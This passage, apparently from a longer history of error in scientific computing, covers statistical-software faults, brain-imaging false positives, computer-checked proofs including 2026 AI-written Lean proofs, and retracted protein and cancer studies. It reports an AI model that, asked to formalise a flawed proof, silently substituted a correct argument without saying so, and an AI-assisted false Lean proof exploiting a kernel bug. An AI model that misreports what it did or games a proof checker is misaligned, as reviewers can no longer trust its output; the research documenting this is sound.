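The economist Bruce McCullough combined the NIST data with tests of how well packages calculate probabilities for standard distributions and generate random numbers. Packages use the probabilities to judge whether a result is statistically significant, and researchers need random numbers for simulations. In *Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software* (1999), McCullough applied these tests to three leading commercial packages, SAS, SPSS and S-PLUS. All three had weak random number generators. S-PLUS also had trouble with correlations, while SAS and SPSS had trouble with nonlinear regression and one kind of analysis of variance.

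Some vendors responded quickly. SHAZAM's makers, whose package McCullough had reviewed in another article, improved its variance formula and replaced a random number generator that had failed some of his tests. In *Does the new version of S-Plus fix num acc. and RNG problems?* (1999), Tim Hesterberg, a statistician at the company behind S-PLUS, urged users to read McCullough's article, offered patches and disputed some details. McCullough had written that the numbers from S-PLUS's generator repeat after about 2 billion draws, but Hesterberg said the true figure was about 4.6 billion billion. He also explained that the generator failed many of the randomness tests because it made 31 random bits at a time while the tests assumed 32, a difference that would hardly matter in normal use.

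Good scores were also useful for selling software. Wolfram's press release *Mathematica achieves unparalleled accuracy as a statistical package* compares Microsoft Excel's answers with NIST's on one nonlinear problem. Excel gave 39.7 for a coefficient whose certified value is 5.28. Wolfram had a commercial interest in the comparison, but anyone could check the figures.

### Excel

Microsoft took much longer to correct Excel, which many more people use for statistics than any of these packages. For the point on the bell curve with two chances in ten million of a lower value, Excel 2000 returned −5,000,000 and Excel 2002 returned −5.06928. The correct value is −5.06896. McCullough and Wilson's *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2000* reported that Microsoft's attempt to repair another function, which draws random numbers from the bell curve, had made it worse. Excel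 2003's new random number generator was supposed to produce values between 0 and 1, but their *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2003* reported that it sometimes produced negative numbers.

Excel's most dangerous fault was in Solver, the tool people used for nonlinear regression. In *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2007*, McCullough and Heiser (2008) tested Solver on a NIST problem with 14 observations and two unknowns. The certified value of the first unknown is 238.94. Solver stopped after eight steps at 454.12, about 90% too high, and displayed the message "Solver has converged to the current solution." Testers count an error that large as zero correct digits. When McCullough and Heiser switched to Solver's other method, it never moved from its starting value of 500, gave a worse fit, and displayed a message that implied even more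 certainty. With default settings, Solver got no digits right on more than half of the 27 nonlinear problems.

Solver did solve some of the problems. But McCullough and Heiser point out that they knew which ones only because they already had the answers. A researcher with new data would see the same message whether Solver had succeeded or failed. Stata fails more helpfully on a notoriously difficult regression. It drops two of the variables and leaves their coefficients at zero, so the user can see that something is wrong. Versions of Excel before 2003 gave completely wrong coefficients for the same problem.

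McCullough and Heiser also warned that passing every NIST test wouldn't make Excel safe, because they had examined only a fraction of its functions. They did examine its "normal probability plot", a chart that should show a straight line when data follow the bell curve. They gave Excel the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which don't follow the curve, and still got a straight line. Microsoft had programmed the chart to compare the data with the wrong distribution, so more accurate calculations wouldn't have fixed it.

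Published tests also make it easy for a company to fix only the published cases. Mélard, in *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2010*, checked for this by testing probability functions on many cases beyond those that earlier critics had printed. Excel 2010 did well on most of the extra cases too, so Microsoft's programmers had evidently repaired the functions themselves. The random number generator had also improved, though these changes had taken sixteen years of critical articles.

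### A default setting in S-PLUS

Hesterberg wrote in 1999 that S-PLUS had generally done better than its competitors in McCullough's tests. But the NIST data didn't cover a newer method, the *generalized additive model*, which epidemiologists were using to estimate how many deaths air pollution causes.

Cold weather, influenza and the time of year affect how many people die each day, and pollution varies with the same things. The epidemiologists therefore estimated the effect of pollution together with two smooth curves, one for temperature and one for the date. S-PLUS did this by *backfitting*. It estimated one part, subtracted it from the data, estimated the next part from what was left, and repeated the cycle until the fit barely improved.

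An invented example shows how this can go wrong. In standard units, the season affects deaths with a strength of 1 and pollution with a strength of 0.01, and the correlation between season and pollution is 0.6. In the first round, the program attributes much of the season's effect to pollution and estimates pollution's strength at 0.61. The next four rounds give 0.226, 0.088, 0.038 and 0.020. Each round removes 64 per cent of the remaining error, so the estimate would approach 0.01 if the program kept going. But if it stops when a round improves the average squared misfit by less than 0.001, the final estimate is 0.020, twice the true value.

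Francesca Dominici and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had used S-PLUS in a large study of the 90 biggest US cities. As Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, report, its default was to stop when the change fell below 0.001 or after ten rounds. They tested the effect with data whose true answer they knew. Starting from eight years of daily deaths among people over 75 in Pittsburgh, they generated 1,000 artificial records in which deaths rose by exactly 0.51 per cent for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. They analysed each record in three ways, and then did the same with the real data from the 90 cities:

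| Method | Average error on the Pittsburgh records | Estimated rise in deaths, 90 cities |
|---|---|---|
| S-PLUS, default settings | 36% too high | 0.41% |
| S-PLUS, much stricter settings | 7% too high | 0.27% |
| Ordinary regression with fixed curves | 2% too high | 0.21% |

The default settings had roughly doubled the published estimate. The error was largest relative to the true effect when that effect was small and when pollution closely followed weather and season. An economist or geneticist studying large effects could have used the same settings for years without trouble.

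In *Computers don't make mistakes, people do*, a message to Stata's mailing list, Pagano (2002) wrote that the mistake had taken five years to discover, and joked that it would never happen to a Stata user. It came to light while the US Environmental Protection Agency was finalising its review of the evidence on particles, according to Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004) in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*. The link between particles and deaths held, and even the lowest estimate, 0.21 per cent, was three and a half times its standard error. However, S-PLUS also understated the uncertainty of its estimates, and the stricter settings didn't correct that.

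The makers of S-PLUS tightened the default convergence tolerance to one ten-millionth and raised the default iteration limit to 30. Nobody had found a mistake in the arithmetic, and users could have changed the settings at any time. Dominici and her colleagues say that accepting the defaults was standard practice in their field until their investigation.

### Brains doing nothing

In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson found a larger problem in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common packages for analysing brain scans. A typical study scans people while they alternate between a task and rest, and looks for parts of the brain where the signal follows the task. The image contains roughly 100,000 small cubes, so some will seem to respond by chance. Researchers therefore look for clusters of neighbouring cubes that all pass a threshold, and the package calculates how large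 a cluster must be for chance to produce one that size in fewer than 5 per cent of studies.

To test this, Eklund and his colleagues took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, made up timetables of tasks, and analysed the scans as if the people had followed them. They then drew small groups at random and ran about three million group analyses, varying the timetable, the amount of blurring and the threshold. Because nobody had performed a task, every cluster the packages reported as significant was false. A correct method would have reported a false cluster in 5 per cent of the analyses, but the worst combinations did so in up to 70 per cent. The loosest threshold in common use, which lets through one cube in a hundred by chance, did much worse than one ten times stricter.

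The main cause was the assumption that noise, which tends to be similar in neighbouring cubes, becomes less similar quickly with distance, along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the similarity fades more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the packages' calculations predicted. All three packages used versions of this assumption, so repeating an analysis in all three would have given a researcher little protection against the error.

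Eklund and his colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need the assumption. To compare two groups, a *permutation test* shuffles the people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. A real difference should produce a cluster larger than 95 per cent of these. The test gave false positives at close to the intended 5 per cent in these comparisons, but it was less reliable in some analyses of a single group.

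"Cluster Failure" first said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. That number was far too high because most studies hadn't used the worst settings, and the journal published a correction. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the riskiest kind of threshold. Even for those papers, the test shows that the method was unreliable, but only a new analysis or a new study could determine whether a particular finding was false.

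### Open code and drug trials

Researchers could read the source code of all three brain-imaging packages, but AFNI had contained a plain programming mistake for 15 years. The error made it search too small a volume when it calculated how large a cluster should be. Eklund's team found it while testing the packages, and AFNI's developers corrected it in 2015.

Open code does seem to help once somebody has found an error. The programmers of Gnumeric, a free spreadsheet, had imitated Excel so closely that they copied many of its mistakes. McCullough reported that within weeks its handful of part-time volunteers had fixed every error he found. But the makers of the commercial packages SHAZAM and S-PLUS also responded promptly, so how much developers cared about statistics probably mattered as much as whether they published their code. McCullough and Heiser asked Microsoft for three things that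 any company could provide without giving up its code: test data with known answers, a description of each algorithm detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce its output, and a proper reference.

The US Food and Drug Administration stated in 2015 that it doesn't require companies to use any particular statistical software, but expects them to document which package and version they used. International guidance on clinical trials says that the software should be reliable and that records of its testing should be available. Regulators don't approve packages, whether closed or open, so the company that submits a drug has to justify its choice.

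Most drug companies used SAS for decades. It comes with tools for checking an installation, and regulators and statisticians knew it well. R, a free package based on the same language as S-PLUS, displays a notice at startup that it comes with "absolutely no warranty." The R Foundation has documented how its developers test the core of the program, but volunteers have written thousands of add-ons that vary in quality, and a company has to assess each one it uses. In November 2021 a group from several drug companies sent the FDA a test submission that used R for its analyses, and the agency's staff ran the code and reproduced the results.

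Many companies have a second programmer repeat the important analyses from the written plan without seeing the first one's code. This catches slips, and if the second programmer uses a different package, it also tests the software. Comparing packages regularly turns up differences that aren't errors. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, SAS by default gives a lower quartile of 1.5 and R gives 1.75, and both follow accepted definitions. SAS rounds 2.5 to 3, while R rounds it to 2 because it rounds ties to the nearest even number. Their defaults also differ in how a common survival analysis treats patients who die on the same day. Statisticians from the drug industry now keep a public catalogue of such differences, called CAMIS, so that a company can explain a mismatch before a regulator asks about it.

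## Computer-checked proofs in mathematics, 1976 to today

Mathematicians expect to be able to follow a proof, whereas people who use a statistics package rarely want to follow its arithmetic. The author of a proof writes out the argument so that referees, and anyone with doubts, can read it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that nobody could read in full, because a computer had done much of it.

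### Four colours

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. To prove it, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed, largely by hand, that this map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 particular arrangements of countries. They then showed that each arrangement is *reducible*, meaning that if a map containing it needs five colours, so does some smaller map. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

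The computer did the second part. In the simplest case, the program checked that every colouring of the ring of countries around an arrangement either extends to the countries inside or becomes one that does after some colours are swapped. A ring of 14 countries, the largest size allowed, has 3¹⁴ + 3 = 4,782,972 colourings with four colours, or 199,291 if we ignore which colour is which. The whole job took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

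In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant accepting the result of an experiment, with the computer as the instrument. When Haken's son lectured on the proof, listeners over forty reportedly distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the 700 pages of work done by hand.

The younger listeners, who distrusted the hand-worked part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem, had the better case. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40 per cent of that part and found a significant error in 1981, which Appel and Haken later repaired. In the 1990s four mathematicians, among them Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, tried to check the proof, gave up, and wrote a simpler one, which still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements.

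### Ninety-nine per cent certain

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Thomas Hales, then at the University of Michigan, announced a proof in 1998, partly done with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduces the infinitely many packings to a few thousand candidates, and computer programs rule out the rivals to Kepler's packing by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof took up some 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

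The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but that they couldn't certify it and had no energy left to try. The journal published the written part in 2005. The 99 per cent was hard to interpret because nobody had a record of how often referees who felt that sure turned out to be right.

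### A checker for every step

In 2003 Hales started a project to write out the entire proof, including the computer calculations, in a formal language that a program could check. Such a language has exact rules for what counts as a statement and what counts as a step. This is a complete theorem in Lean, the language that most AI systems for mathematics now use:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
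```

The statement stands between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is `rfl`, the rule that anything equals itself. The two sides look different, so the checker replaces them with their definitions. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the next number. It defines addition by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* plus the number after *m* is the number after *n* + *m*. Using the second rule twice and the first once turns 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is 4. The sides match, so the checker accepts the proof. If the statement had 5 instead of 4, they would never match, and the checker would reject it. (For speed, Lean normally does such sums with a built-in arithmetic routine, which is one more piece of code to trust.)

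Longer proofs combine smaller ones. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. If `h` is such a function and `p` is a proof of P, then `h p` is a proof of Q. The checker confirms that `p` proves the statement `h` requires, and rejects the step if it doesn't. A hard theorem may need millions of these checks, but each is simple.

The program that makes the comparisons is the *kernel*. People usually find proofs with much larger search programs, or now with AI, and any of these may be faulty. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this does no harm because whatever finds a proof has to give the kernel a complete *proof object*, which the kernel checks from scratch. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, call this design a natural fit for AI. Checking an answer can be easier and more reliable than finding it, which is also why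 James Wilkinson put his answers back into the equations.

The kernel can be short. In HOL Light, the system Hales mainly used, it is about 400 lines. Lean's is longer, but other people can write their own checkers and run the same proof through them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) counts 36 checkers in a public collection for Lean.

### Formal versions of both proofs

Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 with a system called Coq. They started from the version of the proof with 633 arrangements. Inside Coq, they wrote a program to test these arrangements, proved that any arrangement it passes is reducible, and then had Coq run it. Readers no longer had to trust the hand-worked part or the program, only Coq's kernel and the computer it ran on.

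Hales and about twenty colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 2014. Checking its inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The work exposed mistakes in the published text, which Hales's team corrected, but none of them invalidated the theorem.

In 1993, supporters of formal proof felt they had to answer the objection that formalising very hard proofs would take an "utterly ridiculous amount of work" (quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*). One theorem took eleven years to formalise, which suggested that the objectors had a point. Formal proof remained a specialist activity until AI systems began to write the proofs.

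### The proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, which Lean's kernel accepted.

In a statement summarised in the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University credits the founding ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who studied how outside forces create singularities. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to several related equations, with a lot of help from AI models. OpenAI denies having seen that unpublished work. The dispute is about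 credit, and checking a proof gives no evidence about who had the idea.

On 26 October the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of a much older result, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem lists them all. About a hundred mathematicians had proved it in some 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, declared it complete in the early 1980s, but one part had a gap, which two mathematicians filled in 2004 with a proof of some 1,200 pages. Remmert and Waldecker treat trust and consensus as part of that history in *Big mathematics*.

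Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The worst was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that this proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom's version proves it by another route, but the classification had rested partly on a broken argument for forty years without expert readers noticing.

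In November Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, so other mathematicians could start checking it by running a program.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero, much as a turning ball keeps the line along its axis in place. Anthropic's paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that an internal AI model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper is five pages long, so a specialist can also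 check it by reading it.

### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one people have in mind. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, where *n* is at least 3. A careless author might state this in Lean for all "natural numbers". That version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

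That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if an author adds a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem applies to nothing, and the kernel still accepts a short proof of it.

The risk grows with the number of definitions. Lean's main library, which experts have checked, doesn't yet define most of the 26 *sporadic* groups, the exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Axiom's statement of the classification therefore depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups in that library, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom managed to prove it.

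The classification theorem says that every finite simple group is on a specific list, so proving it partly checks the definitions of the groups on that list. If a faulty definition had replaced one of the real groups with something else, that group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no sound proof could exist. But a definition that put too many groups on the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still go through. Reviewers therefore need to look hardest for definitions that are too broad.

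Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. In October OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

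Buzzard proposes four questions about any such code:

1. Does it state the theorem that people think it states?
2. Does it compile?
3. Does it rely only on the accepted axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The third question matters because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean's Comparator tool automates much of this checking by comparing a submitted proof with a separate, trusted file that contains the statement, and by allowing only three standard axioms. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

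A formal proof can be difficult to check even with a computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

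Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so invalid content there could go unnoticed. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan exploited the same gap to write a short proof of `False`, the statement that Lean defines as having no proof. The proof served as a known-answer test: a sound kernel would have rejected it, so Lean's kernel was broken whatever anyone believed about the Collatz conjecture. De Moura's team had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

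Nanoda did check the part that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof used an expression that this bug let through. Using two kernels with unrelated bugs protects well against accidents, because both bugs will rarely affect the same proof written in good faith. It protects much less against a person or AI system searching for a false proof that both kernels accept. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been reported shortly before, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

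Lawrence Paulson, a Cambridge computer scientist who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) defends an older design by Robin Milner, in which the program can create theorems only through a few trusted functions and needs no stored proof objects. Paulson compares storing them for a second checker to towing a spare car, and in this case the second checker failed too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI system run by OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for the second checker, although these bugs were found by a deliberate search, not in a proof that anyone had believed.

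Lean's developers then tried to prove a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote a new checker, or kernel, called con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that runs con-leche could also contain a bug, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. Each step makes an unnoticed error less likely, but some assumptions remain. De Moura says that rechecking with outside kernels doesn't yet work for proofs of tens of millions of lines.

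Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The known exploits came from deliberate attempts to find a bug.

### The written proof and the checked one

A paper and its proof code may contain different arguments, and most mathematicians read only the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave an AI model a true theorem about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof that did not confirm the original argument.

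Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses five, which makes it weaker. A second estimate differs from the Lean version in form and method. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The gap matters to mathematicians who want to use the sharper estimate in other work, because no kernel has checked it. They conclude that the written proof needs ordinary peer review, which seems right.

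### Whether anyone has to understand it

Hales has strong reason to welcome computer-checked proofs, since referees could not fully verify his own proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026) writes that what matters is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. On that view, it is enough for a kernel to have checked a theorem, even if nobody has absorbed the proof.

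Others think this misses the point of mathematics. In the summer of 2026 a group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes Ursula Martin of Oxford, who sees the value of mathematics in understanding and judgement, not just in solving challenge problems. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, sees fantastic possibilities in AI as an honest research assistant but calls most of what is happening "a total mess". Coda Story reports a fear that nobody will be left to understand or vouch for what machines prove. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that in September 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to declare an AI "emergency".

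According to Leiden University's summary (2026), the declaration asks researchers to disclose the AI tools and prompts they used, and says that humans, not AI, should be the authors and take full responsibility. Both OpenAI and Anthropic depart from this. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, and Claude signed Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, worries about easily produced, inaccurate drafts whose errors spread as other people build on them. A kernel is a good defence against such errors, but only for results whose main theorems have formal proofs.

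Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about a difficult proof of his, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Johan Commelin led a team that put it into Lean, made minor corrections and simplified it, though they didn't fully understand the argument when they began. Scholze described Lean as an assistant for navigating the "thick jungle" of the proof. People wrote that version line by line, which nobody will do with 43 million lines. For the classification, Axiom published a conventional paper on the one theorem whose old proof had failed, so group theorists can at least read the part that changed.

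## Shared code, common samples and repeated analyses, 1992 to today

Unlike a formal proof, most published data analyses leave out some of what a checker needs. The reader gets a description and some finished graphs, while the data and programs stay with the researchers, who may not be able to repeat the work themselves.

In the mid-1980s, Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford University, which used seismic echoes to make pictures of underground rock, noticed that its members usually struggled to redo their own calculations a few months after finishing a project. In 1991 the group began to keep each document together with everything used to produce it. In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) proposed that every figure caption should have a button that recalculates the figure from its data, parameters and programs.

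The group used *makefiles*, scripts that list the files each result depends on and the commands that create it. Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout describe four standard commands in *Reproducible electronic documents*. `make burn` deletes the figures, `make build` recomputes them, `make view` displays them, and `make clean` removes leftover files. Deleting the figures first is a good test, because the rebuild would fail or give a different picture if someone had retouched a figure by hand or lost a data file. The group designed the system for readers, but found that authors often gained the most from it. The group classed only 276 of the 483 result files in one report and three textbooks as easily reproducible.

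Rebuilding a figure can also expose a graph made from an old version of the data. But like any reproduction, it repeats any mistakes in the program or the data. The nine commercial seismic packages in Les Hatton's comparison could each have reproduced their own pictures exactly, even though they disagreed badly with one another.

### Proteins in a mirror

Between 2001 and 2005 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California published five papers on the structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE, and all the structures were wrong. Proteins of this kind pump drugs out of cells, so the work attracted attention. Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that the five papers received 729 citations.

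To find a protein's shape, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of it and record thousands of spots, each labelled with three whole numbers (*h*, *k*, *l*). A spot's brightness gives the strength of a wave, written |*F*|, but not its *phase*, the position of its peaks relative to those of the other waves. Calculating a map of the protein requires both. One way to find the phases is to soak heavy atoms such as mercury into the crystal, which makes opposite spots differ slightly in strength:

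$$\Delta=|F(h,k,l)|-|F(-h,-k,-l)|$$

A program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two terms, which reversed the sign of every Δ. The group didn't notice because the map was still readable. Crystallographers work out the positions of the heavy atoms from the size of the differences, not their sign, so they always get two candidate arrangements, each the mirror image of the other, and try both. With correct data, only the right arrangement gives a readable map. With reversed data, the wrong arrangement gives a readable map of the protein's mirror image.

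Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reversed the signs in data from two other proteins and found that the usual quality statistics hardly changed. The remaining clue was the twist of the protein's helices, which is nearly always right-handed. Jeffrey could see this twist in a map with a resolution of 3.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but hardly at all at 4.5, the resolution of Chang's first structure.

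Chang's group then fitted normal right-handed helices into a left-handed map. The fit was poor, but they blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted sixteen copies of the model at once, which improved the score. They also left out the weakest data. Jeffrey suspects that the group gave priority to reaching a publishable score over checking how well the model matched the map.

Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins in London, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why." In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher in Zurich published a clear structure of a related protein that didn't match Chang's. Chang traced the fault to about ten lines of the program and retracted three papers that December. The other two retractions followed in 2007.

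The program's source code was unavailable, so outsiders could not have found the swap by reading it. Publishing the code would have helped only if somebody had read those ten lines. Anyone who reran the program on the same data would have confirmed the wrong structure, and the five papers gave one another little support because they shared the fault. Testing the program on data from a well-understood protein would have worked much better, because the map would have come out as a mirror image of the known structure. Jeffrey recommends using widely tested software, which would also have avoided the error.

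Comparing a model with a known structure doesn't always expose errors so clearly. One part of MsbA resembles part of a protein whose structure was already known, but Jeffrey found that for MsbA from one species, the wrong model matched that structure slightly better than the corrected model did. The group knew about the resemblance when they built the wrong model, which may have influenced them.

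### The Duke cancer predictors

In late 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and their colleagues at Duke University announced a way to predict which chemotherapy drugs would help a particular patient. They used *microarrays*, chips covered with short strands of DNA that bind RNA from thousands of genes and so show how active each gene is. For each drug, they compared the most sensitive and most resistant of 60 standard cancer cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most, and used them to build a model that classified patients' tumours as sensitive or resistant.

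Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the Duke team's method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look at it. The cell-line data and the code that built the models were public. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), Baggerly and Coombes still couldn't reproduce the results, because the papers didn't adequately explain what the Duke team had done. They had to work backwards from the published files, which they called "forensic bioinformatics" in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009).

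The published genes for the drug cisplatin didn't separate the sensitive cells from the resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene's readings with those from the next row of the data table, the two groups separated clearly. The Duke list had slipped by one row, so each gene name was paired with its neighbour's readings.

They still didn't know which cell lines the team had used. They guessed, ran the Duke software, and counted how many of the 45 published entries it returned after allowing for the slip. Then they tried every possible change to the status of a single cell line, kept the best one, and repeated the search. The count rose from 30 to 36 to 41, and the resulting picture matched the published one exactly. The software never returned the other four, which were the ones the paper had singled out as making the predictor biologically plausible. Two weren't on the chips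 that had produced the data.

Other mistakes affected which patients would get a drug. A predictor with the sensitive and resistant labels reversed would recommend a drug to the patients it was least likely to help. For doxorubicin, the Duke team classed 23 patients as sensitive and 99 as resistant, whereas the leukaemia study they cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. For every drug for which Baggerly and Coombes had more than one source, the labels had been swapped at least once.

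Cyclophosphamide works only after the body has converted it into another substance. It has no direct effect on cells in a dish, so the cell lines can't show who will respond to it. Yet a 2007 paper reported that the predictor would rank a patient who responded above one who didn't 94 per cent of the time. Baggerly and Coombes's approximation gave 35 per cent, and guessing would give 50. When they followed the whole method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

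Three clinical trials were already using the predictors. Duke suspended them in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the method. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report that all the validation samples in a newly posted data set were mislabeled. The university's leaders didn't show it to the reviewers because they feared it would bias the review. The reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they couldn't find a description detailed enough to replicate the findings. The trials resumed in early 2010, and a total of 127 patients had enrolled by July.

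The National Cancer Institute then asked for the original measurements. The statistician William Barry found some of them, and they differed from the figures the Duke team had supplied. The cisplatin predictor's results were significantly associated with the supplied figures, but the association disappeared when Barry used the originals. Duke ended the trials. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) states that Potti had altered several data sets, including the one sent to the institute. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying this.

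Hidden code was therefore only a small part of the Duke failure. Even perfect code and documentation can't show that a data file is genuine, so somebody has to compare the file with the original records. Potti's co-authors were best placed to do this, but Duke later surveyed 162 investigators on 40 of his papers and found that none had called for a retraction before the university contacted them.

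### The same RNA in every machine

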